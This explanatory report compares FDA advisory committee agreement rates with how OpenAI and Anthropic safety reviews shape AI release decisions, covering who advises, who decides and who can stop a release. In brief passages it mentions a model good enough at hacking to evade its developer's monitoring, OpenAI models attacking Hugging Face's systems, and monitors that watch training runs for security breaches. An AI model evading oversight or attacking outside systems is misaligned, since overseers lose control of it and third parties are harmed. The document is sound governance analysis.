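# Measuring whether frontier AI safety reviews change release decisions

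## What it means for a safety review to change a release

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, examine a new model for dangers before releasing it. For example, staff test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold up when people try to get past them. The staff write up their findings, and a senior person, usually at the company that will sell the model, decides whether to release it. An outsider may well ask whether the review changes what the company releases, when, to whom and with what safeguards, or only ratifies a decision the company had already made.

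Approval records alone cannot show whether safety reviews change releases. Suppose the reviewers at two companies have approved every model they were given. At the first company, developers know what the reviewers look for and fix problems months ahead, so the reviewers find little to object to. At the second, the reviewers find plenty to object to, but they have no power to block a release and have stopped trying. The reviews have a large effect on what the first company releases and little effect at the second, although both companies have the same approval record.

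### What counts as a change

A safety review is a company's formal assessment of a model's risks and safeguards, made to inform a decision about releasing or using the model. The definition includes use because a company can run a model internally, which is called internal deployment, whether or not it releases the model publicly. A release decision covers whether, when, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available, and a review could change any of these.

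An override is a final decision that goes against the reviewers' recommendation. Executives may release a model the reviewers wanted to hold back, or hold back one the reviewers had cleared. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. Influence is the difference between what the company decided and what it would have decided without the review.

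Anyone can identify an override by comparing the reviewers' recommendation with the company's decision. Influence is harder to identify because it depends on what the company would have done without the review. A review can influence a release even when it is overridden. For example, the reviewers might recommend cancelling a release, and the chief executive might refuse but agree to ship the model with a stricter filter. Reviewers can also agree with a decision without influencing it, as when they clear a model that the company would have shipped anyway.

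The obvious test of a review is whether it ever blocks anything. This is too narrow, because most of what a review could do to a release falls well short of blocking it. A scale with five grades does better:

| Effect on the release | What the company does | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Releases the model as planned | The reviewers raise no objection, or raise one that changes nothing |
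| Safeguards added | Keeps the date and the customers but adds protections | A new filter stops the model from answering questions about dangerous pathogens |
| Access restricted | Offers the model to fewer people than planned | Only vetted security firms can use it |
| Delayed | Releases the model later than planned | Engineers take six weeks to repair a flaw |
| Cancelled | Drops the release | The model stays inside the company, or the company shelves it |

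A search for blocked releases finds the bottom row and misses the three above it. Drug regulation has real examples of this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can ask panels of outside experts, called advisory committees, to vote on whether it should approve a drug. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, found six drugs that a committee voted against at one meeting and supported at a later one. The FDA approved all six after the later vote. Somebody counting only the drugs that never reached the market would find nothing here, although every one of them had run into an objection and come back. (Whether the committees caused the wait is another matter, since the FDA may have had the same doubts on its own.)

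The blocking test can also overstate a review's influence. A company might cancel a model because it costs too much to run, and if the reviewers had objected to its release, the cancellation will look like the result of their review.

The five grades run only roughly from mild to severe, since a two-day delay probably hurts a company less than withholding a model from the general public. One release can also earn more than one grade. A more serious problem is that each grade describes a change from the plan before the review, so an outsider who doesn't know that plan can't assign a grade. For example, a company that opens a model to only a handful of customers may be acting on a reviewer's warning, or it may not have enough computers to serve anyone else.

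### How an FDA advisory committee works

To study whether advice influences decisions, a researcher needs many cases in which both were recorded. The FDA has decades of such records.

According to the FDA, its committees ordinarily have nine standing members, who serve for one to four years. Most are physician-researchers, statisticians and other scientists. Most committees also have a consumer representative and an industry representative, though the FDA now rarely allows employees of the companies it regulates to serve. For a particular meeting, the agency can add temporary members, such as patients or specialists in the disease at issue.

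The FDA usually chooses whether to call an advisory committee meeting. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes how these meetings work. Members receive briefing papers two to three weeks ahead, and the public can read them at least 48 hours ahead. At the meeting, the company that makes the product presents its case and FDA staff present theirs. Members of the public who signed up in advance can speak, typically in a one-hour session. The committee asks questions, discusses the evidence and votes on questions that FDA staff wrote. Meetings often last five hours or more, but committee members typically get no more than an hour and a half for questions, deliberation and voting.

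The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends that members vote simultaneously, so that early votes do not sway later ones. It advises against secret ballots and recommends that each member's name and vote be read aloud for the public record. Members usually explain their votes afterwards. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (Greenberg, Hopen and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,021 votes that members of the cancer-drug committee cast between 2008 and 2022, and found explanations for 97% of them. Fewer than one in ten of those explanations mentioned difficulty deciding how to vote, so a yes or no seems to capture what these advisers thought in most cases, at least on that committee.

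Then the FDA decides. The vote does not bind it.

This record is so useful because many of the questions are what Daval and Kesselheim call "confirmable", meaning the agency must either follow the answer or not. Whether a drug should be approved is a confirmable question, but what the industry could do to improve access to a device is not, because no later decision could contradict the answer. The law also requires open meetings, with few exceptions. Daval and colleagues collected 409 committee meetings on human drugs from 2010 to 2021 and could classify the topics of all but two, which the FDA had closed to the public. Other agencies also consult outside experts, but researchers have studied their records less. The Environmental Protection Agency must by law explain any departure from the advice of its clean-air advisers, but Daval and Kesselheim knew of no study that counts how often it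 departs.

Daval and Kesselheim point out, however, that the FDA does not routinely give its reasons for convening an advisory committee, for choosing the questions, or for how it responds to the advice. Researchers can therefore see the committee's vote and the FDA's decision much more clearly than whether the vote affected the decision.

The system's future has also been in some doubt. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said in September 2025 that the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. He thought them redundant and a lot of work. Critics replied that dropping them would shield the agency's decisions from scrutiny. But the votes have continued. RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists, reported in July 2026 that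 a committee had met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma. That September, the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new voting members.

### Four explanations of agreement

The FDA has usually done what its advisory committees voted for. Daval and colleagues take the consistency of that agreement as a sign that the committees play a key role in the agency's decisions. They may be right, but agreement alone doesn't show this. They themselves name three possible explanations: the advisers persuade the agency, the advisers predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency arranges the committee to favour the decision it wants. Anticipation is a fourth possible explanation.

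When most people call a review effective, they mean that it persuaded the agency. The advisers notice something in the evidence, or weigh it differently, and the agency changes its mind. To show this, a researcher would want to know the agency's position before the meeting. The FDA's presentation gives some idea of that position, but the staff who present are not always the officials who decide.

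Hearing the FDA present its reading of a trial may also help advisers predict the agency's decision. But their votes can match that decision without any guessing or flattery. If a drug plainly works, competent advisers and FDA staff will both see it, even if neither group considers the other's view. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 15 studies in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, point out that close agreement can arise without the votes having any causal effect on the decision.

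Forrest and colleagues also report a suggestion from the literature that committees give the agency legitimacy and "political cover". An official who already wants to approve a controversial drug may find it easier to do so after a favourable vote. If the official would not have approved the drug otherwise, the vote had a lot of influence, even though it changed nobody's opinion of the drug. It had none if the official would have gone ahead anyway. The same could be true for an AI company that wants a clean safety review to point to.

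The least flattering explanation is that the FDA arranges the outcome. BioCentury's *FDA's advisory committee plans are disappointing* describes committee meetings at their worst as "superficial performances with predetermined outcomes". The FDA can decline to call a meeting when it expects an unwelcome answer. It also writes the questions, and wording matters. Greenberg and colleagues quote a member who thought a drug should win approval but disliked having to vote on whether its benefits outweighed its risks. The FDA can also shape the membership. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members filled half of the voting places at 88 drug meetings between 2017 and 2021. The FDA has a good reason to appoint them, since a panel on a rare disease needs people who know the disease,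 but an agency that wanted a friendlier panel could use the same power.

It can be hard to tell whether a regulator's agreement with its advisers reflects their independent influence, as a recent FDA panel shows. In June 2026 Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, reported on the membership of a panel that would consider easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The next month, narrow majorities of the panel voted to let compounding pharmacies, which make medicines for individual patients, use four of them. The FDA had not yet decided when Fidler (2026) reported the votes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. If the FDA follows the panel, a simple tally will count four more agreements. But the majorities were so thin that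 a few different appointments might have reversed the result. This does not prove that anyone picked the members for their votes, but agreement in this case would be poor evidence of independent influence.

Some meetings skip most of the procedure. The National Center for Health Research's *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* describes two-hour "expert panels" at which speakers chosen by the FDA take easy questions from officials, with no written evidence for the public and little dissent from the commissioner's view. The centre is a critic of these panels, so its description may be one-sided. If it is accurate, though, an outsider would learn almost nothing from such a panel's agreement with the agency.

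The remaining case is anticipation, in which people who expect the reviewers to object make changes before the review. This is how the careful developers in the opening example got their run of approvals. A drug manufacturer that expects a committee to ask for a second trial may run one before it applies, and an AI developer that expects objections to a model's knowledge of pathogens may take that material out of the training data. The reviewers then approve, the release goes ahead, and the case counts as agreement. It is "unchanged" on the outcome scale because nothing about the release changes after the review begins.

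Because developers anticipate reviews, the definition of influence must also specify what "without the review" means. It could mean that the company called off a single review a week before it was due. The developers would already have made their fixes, so the same model would have gone out, and the influence of that review would be zero. It could also mean that the company had never held reviews and the developers knew it, in which case they would probably have skipped some of the fixes. The first comparison tests whether a particular review caught anything. Judging whether reviews are worth having requires the second, because only it counts the fixes developers made in anticipation of a review.

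Anticipation can also undermine a review. Developers can learn to satisfy the reviewers' tests without making the model safer, and reviewers can recommend only what they think executives will accept. Reviewers who do this can become as powerless as those in the opening example, even though their recommendations closely match the executives' decisions.

Of the four explanations, anticipation is probably the hardest to check. Forrest and colleagues suggest that studies of influence on the FDA are scarce partly because informal influence works through indirect channels that are hard to test. They were writing about outside pressure on the agency, but safety reviews present much the same difficulty. When a developer fixes a problem early, it never comes to a vote by the reviewers or an override by the executives, so an outsider will learn of the fix only if somebody wrote down what the model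 was like before and why the developer changed it.

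## How the labs' reviews lead to a release decision

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how a safety review should reach the people who decide on a release. At OpenAI, a group of advisers makes a recommendation and the chief executive accepts or rejects it, much as the FDA does with an advisory committee's vote. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the official in charge of its safety policy, and nobody has to make a formal recommendation first. An agreement rate is therefore fairly easy to define at OpenAI but hard at Anthropic.

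The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and staff may not always follow them when a launch date is close. But the rules help an outsider work out where to look for influence, because a reviewer who cannot stop or change a release can affect it only by persuading someone who can.

### What OpenAI's reviewers look at

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training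 meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools they had in 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A review begins with automated tests, which every covered model undergoes before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests, with the highest settings and the best supporting software available. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to draw them out.

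Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or, if the evidence is too thin, ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside testers. The group also considers how good the tests were and whatever other evidence it has, so an outsider who saw only the scores could not always predict its conclusion.

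For a model that has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk is left. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and recommend stronger ones or different terms of release.

The group's requests can therefore lead to most of the outcomes on the scale. It can ask for added safeguards or restricted access, and a request for more testing may cause a delay. Cancellation is not among the listed requests, although the group could presumably keep finding the safeguards inadequate. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. Even a very influential group would probably cause mostly small changes, which is another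 reason not to judge it by the number of releases it blocks.

Some releases skip most of this process. OpenAI's framework applies when a deployment could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. This covers new frontier models and big changes to how OpenAI offers an existing one, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI expects that many deployments will reuse existing safeguards and that most may need few new ones.

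This reuse makes releases harder to score. Suppose a review leads OpenAI to add a filter to one model, and the next five models inherit it. All five are released as planned and count as "unchanged", although none would have the filter without the earlier review. Starting safeguards early causes a similar problem. OpenAI's policy is to begin work on them when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before the group formally decides that it has crossed one. The plan the group sees may therefore already contain much of what the group would have asked for.

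### Who decides at OpenAI

The group's recommendation goes to OpenAI's "Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the participation of the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

A decision made without the group would be left out of an agreement rate because there would be no recommendation to compare it with. Yet a chief executive who bypasses the advisers has arguably ignored them more thoroughly than one who hears them out and disagrees. A careful tally would need to list these cases separately, and an outsider could do that only if OpenAI disclosed them.

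Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and Leadership may reappoint them. The FDA chooses its advisers too, but they come from outside the agency and vote by name in public. OpenAI's advisers work for the person they advise and depend on that person for their place in the group. That gives them a reason to soften their advice, though they may still be frank, and they know the models far better than an outsider would.

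The chair of the Safety Advisory Group makes any final decisions the group needs, so a divided group could send the chief executive the same one-line recommendation as a united one, unless somebody also recorded the dissent. At the FDA, if a committee votes seven to six, anybody can see the split after the meeting.

The board is above the chief executive and can reverse a release decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review release decisions and require reports from Leadership. The framework does not separately authorize the committee to delay a launch, but OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

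The committee can use that power only if it hears about a problem in time. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes", but the framework does not require it to approve each launch or to see the advisers' recommendation before the chief executive acts on it. The lack of an objection therefore does not show that the committee examined a release and agreed to it.

OpenAI commits to documenting the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives, the group's decision and its reasons. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for very sensitive information. Much of a decision record (a dated log of the release plan, the reviewers' recommendation, the final decision and the reasons) should therefore already exist inside the company. The release plan as it stood before the review may be the hardest part to recover, because the framework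 does not require anyone to write it down.

### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers smaller disasters than the older document. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework also adds manipulation and loss of human control to the list of dangers.

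The new document changes much less about who decides. For details of release decisions, OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the new document. The main addition is a second board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the legal provider of the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee those models' risks for EU purposes. It is unclear whether they could hold back a European release against the chief executive's wishes, since the new document gives them oversight but does not specify a veto.

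The May framework also adds a requirement that OpenAI write down, before deployment, why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might stop holding. An outsider with access to this justification could later check whether any of those conditions had occurred and whether OpenAI then reconsidered. For models under the EU's AI Act, the company says it will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. A review could therefore affect a model months after its release, and researchers who stop tracking the model at launch would miss that effect.

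In August, a dispute broke out over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which supplied evidence for release decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had done so at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams now have separate responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

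The Safety Advisory Group is a different body, and this reorganisation may not have changed its powers. But it can only judge the evidence it receives. Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture. If so, a danger that spans several fields could go unnoticed. OpenAI's framework gives the example of a model that is good enough at hacking to evade the company's monitoring, which could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. However, a head of safety who hears from all the research leaders may be well placed to notice such a danger. It is too early to say which arrangement gives the group better evidence, and little public information bears on the question.

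OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company would also revise the framework itself. By then OpenAI's models had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and its unreleased Astra model had shown signs of reaching the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which led OpenAI to pause some of its work. The company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the planned revision a rewrite.

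The old rules were probably still in force three months later. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, describes the model's tests and safeguards and still uses the same three categories and the High and Critical levels. That month OpenAI also began a pilot in which four outside organisations assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

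If OpenAI follows its current procedure, the Safety Advisory Group will review the next framework and Leadership will decide whether to adopt it. The chief executive can therefore change the standard as well as decide whether a model meets it, though the board can step in.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, bases the procedure on the Risk Report, a periodic published assessment of the risks of Anthropic's models. The company's specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and gaps in the argument, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about any development or deployment plans that depend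 on it. Afterwards they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that selects some of the company's directors.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member who carries out the policy. The job includes approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviewing major contracts and interpreting the policy where it is unclear. On paper, the officer has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisers, because the officer helps make the decision. How much stronger depends on questions the policy leaves open, such as what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree, and who can remove the officer.

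Giving a safety official part of the release decision may improve safety, but it makes the official's influence harder to see. If the official has doubts about a model and persuades the chief executive to delay its release, they announce one decision and no override occurs. The same is true if the chief executive persuades the official to drop those doubts.

Internal feedback is the closest thing Anthropic has to independent advice. Someone with access to it could look for reports that the chief executive and the officer approved despite serious objections from colleagues. This would be only a rough guide, because the feedback concerns the quality of the assessment and need not include a view on release. A specialist might think a report is badly argued but still believe the model is safe to release.

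Timing is another difficulty. An FDA committee typically considers one product, and the agency then decides on it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months, and it can release new models between reports. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, Anthropic must publish an analysis of that model too. But the sequence of drafting, feedback and joint approval applies to the Risk Report. For a launch between reports, the policy relies mainly on the officer's general duty to approve deployment decisions.

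To measure the effect of a Risk Report, a researcher would first have to work out which releases it could have affected. Some of the models it covers may already have been on sale for months. The report might lead Anthropic to strengthen the safeguards on those models or withdraw the models, but it could not have changed the decision to release them.

The policy also has fewer fixed rules than it once did, so more depends on who makes the judgement. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it commits to the industry-wide measures only under certain conditions.

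### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

The board and the Trust usually hear about a decision after the chief executive and the officer have made it. They can object, and a company's board normally has authority over its chief executive, but the policy does not require anyone to ask them first.

The exception covers cases where Anthropic might argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The policy calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

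This argument might deserve extra scrutiny. Every company can make it about every other company, and executives competing for customers have more reason to find it convincing than the members of the Trust do.

The protection the rule gives depends on what counts as a major role. A Risk Report might spend forty pages on safeguards and two on competitors, but the case for release could still look weak without those two pages. The policy has no test for such a case, and the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include interpreting the policy. The officer is also one of the two people whose decision might need approval, and so helps decide whether their own decision needs it. The board and the Trust receive the report afterwards and could dispute that interpretation, but the model might already be in use by then.

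OpenAI has a similar rule about rivals but names no extra approver. If another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The chief executive or a delegate still makes the final decision within these limits.

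Anthropic's policy also commits it to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise for when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It would be hard for an outsider to check whether Anthropic had kept these promises, because both depend on what the company believes about its competitors, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply.

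In April, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and required regular briefings for the Trust. These changes should help the Trust notice a bad decision but do not let it stop one, and an outside review may arrive only after the chief executive and the officer have decided.

The board has more control over the policy itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework need only Leadership's approval unless the board chooses to intervene.

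Anthropic also gives many employees a chance to notice problems by sharing the complete Risk Report with at least 200 of them and a lightly redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July, all of those staff were to receive the complete version. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures. This check could establish that the internal feedback reached the chief executive before the decision, but not that it affected the decision. Anthropic does not intend the check to judge outcomes.

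### Decisions about use inside the company

A review can also affect a model that is still only deployed internally. OpenAI's framework covers agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier ones. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs protections against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, as it does for a public release.

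OpenAI gives lower-level staff more power over experiments already under way. In August, it described a system that monitors its more capable models during training and testing with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An engineer on call may therefore be able to stop a training run more easily than the Safety Advisory Group can stop a launch. A long enough pause would delay the model's release, but a researcher comparing the group's recommendations with final decisions would miss that delay.

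Anthropic's Risk Reports need not cover a model used only by staff unless the company finds that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models, either through misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings or by automating research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold. The company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses such risks beyond those it has already analysed publicly.

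Anthropic may therefore be using a model well before the next Risk Report covers it. When that happens, the report must explain how the company decided to use the model and whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. The explanation comes too late to change the original decision, but it may still be quite informative, because a company that has to explain its decisions later has a reason to keep notes when it makes them.

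### Who advises, who decides and who can stop a release

The entries below describe formal powers under the companies' published rules and commitments.

| Company | Adviser | Decider | Body able to stop a release | Is the recommendation published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, which Leadership appoints | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse a decision; its Safety and Security Committee can delay a release | No commitment to publish it, though OpenAI promises to give its own reasoning for major releases |
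| Anthropic | Specialists who draft the Risk Report and colleagues who comment on it; no formal recommendation | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each withhold approval, but only when a comparison with rivals plays a major role | There is none to publish; Anthropic publishes a redacted Risk Report |

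## How often the FDA has followed its advisory committees

Five studies of votes cast between 2001 and 2022 found that the FDA's decisions matched its advisory committees' votes in 72% to 88% of cases. Without published recommendations, outsiders cannot work out how often executives at OpenAI or Anthropic follow the advice they get.

The studies' findings differ more on the cases where the FDA did not follow its advisers. One study found that the FDA was usually stricter than its advisers in these cases, and another found that it was usually more lenient. Both can be right, because the result depends on how long after the vote the researchers checked the FDA's decision.

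### The agreement rates

The earliest of these counts is in *Suboptimum Use of FDA Drug Advisory Committees* (2006), a letter to *The Lancet* from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. The group's researchers sorted 71 committee votes from 2001 to 2004 by whether they favoured the drug, then checked what the FDA did in the following 12 months. The FDA went against 20 of the votes, or 28%. Daval and colleagues cite this as the rate for new drugs from 1997 to 2006, but the letter used that longer period for other questions, such as how often FDA staff gave a presentation. With only 71 votes, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 40%, allowing only for chance.

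A much broader study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), examined all 376 FDA meetings with a vote from 2008 to 2015, including some on medical devices. It found that the agency's final action went against the committee 22% of the time. The FDA was more restrictive than the committee in three quarters of those disagreements. Of the 83 disagreements, 62 were unfavourable decisions after a favourable vote and 21 went the other way, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* ("AdComm" means advisory committee). The unfavourable decisions became less common over the period, with almost half of the 62 in 2008 and 2009 and fewer than a tenth in 2014 and 2015.

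Daval and colleagues read the FDA's minutes of 409 drug committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021, counting a day with two drugs on the agenda as two meetings. They excluded meetings without a vote on a regulatory action, tied votes, votes that a later vote replaced, and a few cases that did not fit their categories. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 of the remaining 298 votes, or 88%. The rate was nearly the same for new drugs (182 of 207), new uses of existing drugs (51 of 57) and safety measures (23 of 26). It was lower, at six of eight, for votes on whether to withdraw drugs or uses that the FDA had approved early, on limited evidence.

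Those figures count each decision as a yes or no. Daval and colleagues could not systematically check whether the FDA approved a new drug for the same patients the committee had in mind, because the voting questions often did not specify which patients. Approving a drug for a narrower group than the advisers wanted therefore still counts as agreement. On the outcome scale, however, an AI release with similar limits would count as "access restricted".

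Two other studies cover the later part of the same period. Chaudhry and colleagues found that, within 12 months, the FDA acted in line with 75 of 88 drug committee recommendations (85%) from 2017 to 2021. They counted three tied votes as disagreements, and without them the rate is 88%. The other study, by 3D Communications, a firm that prepares companies for committee meetings, covered 133 meetings on drugs, biological products and devices from 2017 to 2022. Gingery (2023), in *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions An Increasingly Rare Event*, reported its finding that the FDA agreed with the committee 86% of the time. The FDA approved six products after a negative vote and rejected 12 after a positive one.

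Agreement seems to have dropped in 2025, when the FDA went against three of seven committee votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved two drugs that committees had voted against and rejected one that a committee had supported. Jefferies put the disagreement rate for 2020 to 2024 at 16%. If the FDA still had a 16% chance of going against each vote, it would go against at least three of seven about 9% of the time. The 2025 figure may reflect a real change under new leaders, but seven votes are too few to establish one.

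| Count | Years of the votes | Votes compared | Agreement | When the outcome was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Citizen | 2001–2004 | 71 | 72% | Within 12 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2008–2015 | 376 | 78% | Within 12 months |
| Daval and colleagues | 2010–2021 | 298 | 88% | On 30 November 2022 |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 2017–2021 | 88 | 85% | Within 12 months |
| 3D Communications, in Gingery | 2017–2022 | 133 | 86% | At the FDA's first decision after the meeting |
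| Jefferies, in BioSpace | 2025 | 7 | 57% | By early January 2026 |

The table's apparent growth in agreement until 2025 may be partly due to comparing counts of different kinds of decision. Zhang and colleagues included safety questions, on which the FDA disagreed with its committees more often, while 3D Communications counted only decisions on applications. Daval and colleagues used one method for all 12 years and found a fairly steady rate, with a low of 73% in 2014. Gingery's article concludes that agreement grew because the rate rose from 78% to 86%. Some of that rise may be real, since 3D Communications found 94% agreement in 2021 and complete agreement in 2022.

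The three studies that cover 2017 to 2021 report similar results, but they draw largely on the same drug votes. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than separate sets of votes would provide, and mostly shows that different researchers read the record in much the same way.

### New drugs after a yes or a no

The FDA can follow positive and negative votes at very different rates, which an overall rate doesn't show. Daval and colleagues report figures for each type of vote on new drugs at two points in time.

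| Committee's vote | When the researchers checked | Votes | Approved | Not approved | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For approval | One year after the vote | 149 | 127 | 22 | 85% |
| Against approval | One year after the vote | 66 | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| For approval | 30 November 2022 | 147 | 142 | 5 | 97% |
| Against approval | 30 November 2022 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

The totals differ slightly because the later count leaves out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug replaced. Six of the eight were negative votes on drugs that the FDA later approved. Including those six would give 26 approvals after 66 negative votes and lower the agreement rate after a negative vote from 67% to 61%.

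Overall agreement on new drugs rose only from 86% to 88% between the two checks, but agreement rose by 12 percentage points after positive votes and fell by 21 after negative ones. The overall rate doesn't show that a third of the drugs with a negative vote eventually reached the market.

Among drugs that the FDA approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive advisory committee vote and 700 days, or nearly two years, after a negative one. The waits after a negative vote varied a lot, with a quarter under 295 days and a quarter over 1,567.

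Daval and colleagues also compared how quickly drugs were approved over the whole follow-up period. Among drugs still awaiting approval at any given time, those with a positive vote were approved at about nine times the rate of those with a negative vote (hazard ratio 9.42, 95% confidence interval 5.99 to 14.80). This comparison uses the timing of each approval, so it does not depend on a cut-off date. It does not show that the votes affected how quickly the FDA acted, because a drug with strong evidence would probably have persuaded both the committee and the agency.

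### Which way the FDA leans

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found that it more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote. Public Citizen found that it was no more likely to go against a favourable vote than an unfavourable one. The studies cover different periods, so the agency may have changed, but one can also get all three findings from the same new-drug votes in the table above.

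One year after the vote, there were 30 disagreements on new drugs. In 22 of them (73%), the FDA had not approved a drug that the committee supported. This is close to the 75% that Zhang and colleagues found, also with a one-year limit. By November 2022 there were 25 disagreements, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug that the committee opposed. The FDA therefore appeared strict at one year and lenient by November 2022, although the committees' votes had not changed.

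Much of this depends on how long after the vote approvals are counted. If a drug is still unapproved after a year, the case counts as disagreement with a yes vote or agreement with a no vote. As the years pass, more drugs in both groups win approval, which raises agreement after yes votes and lowers it after no votes. A longer follow-up therefore tends to make the FDA look more lenient, even if its attitude to its advisers stays the same.

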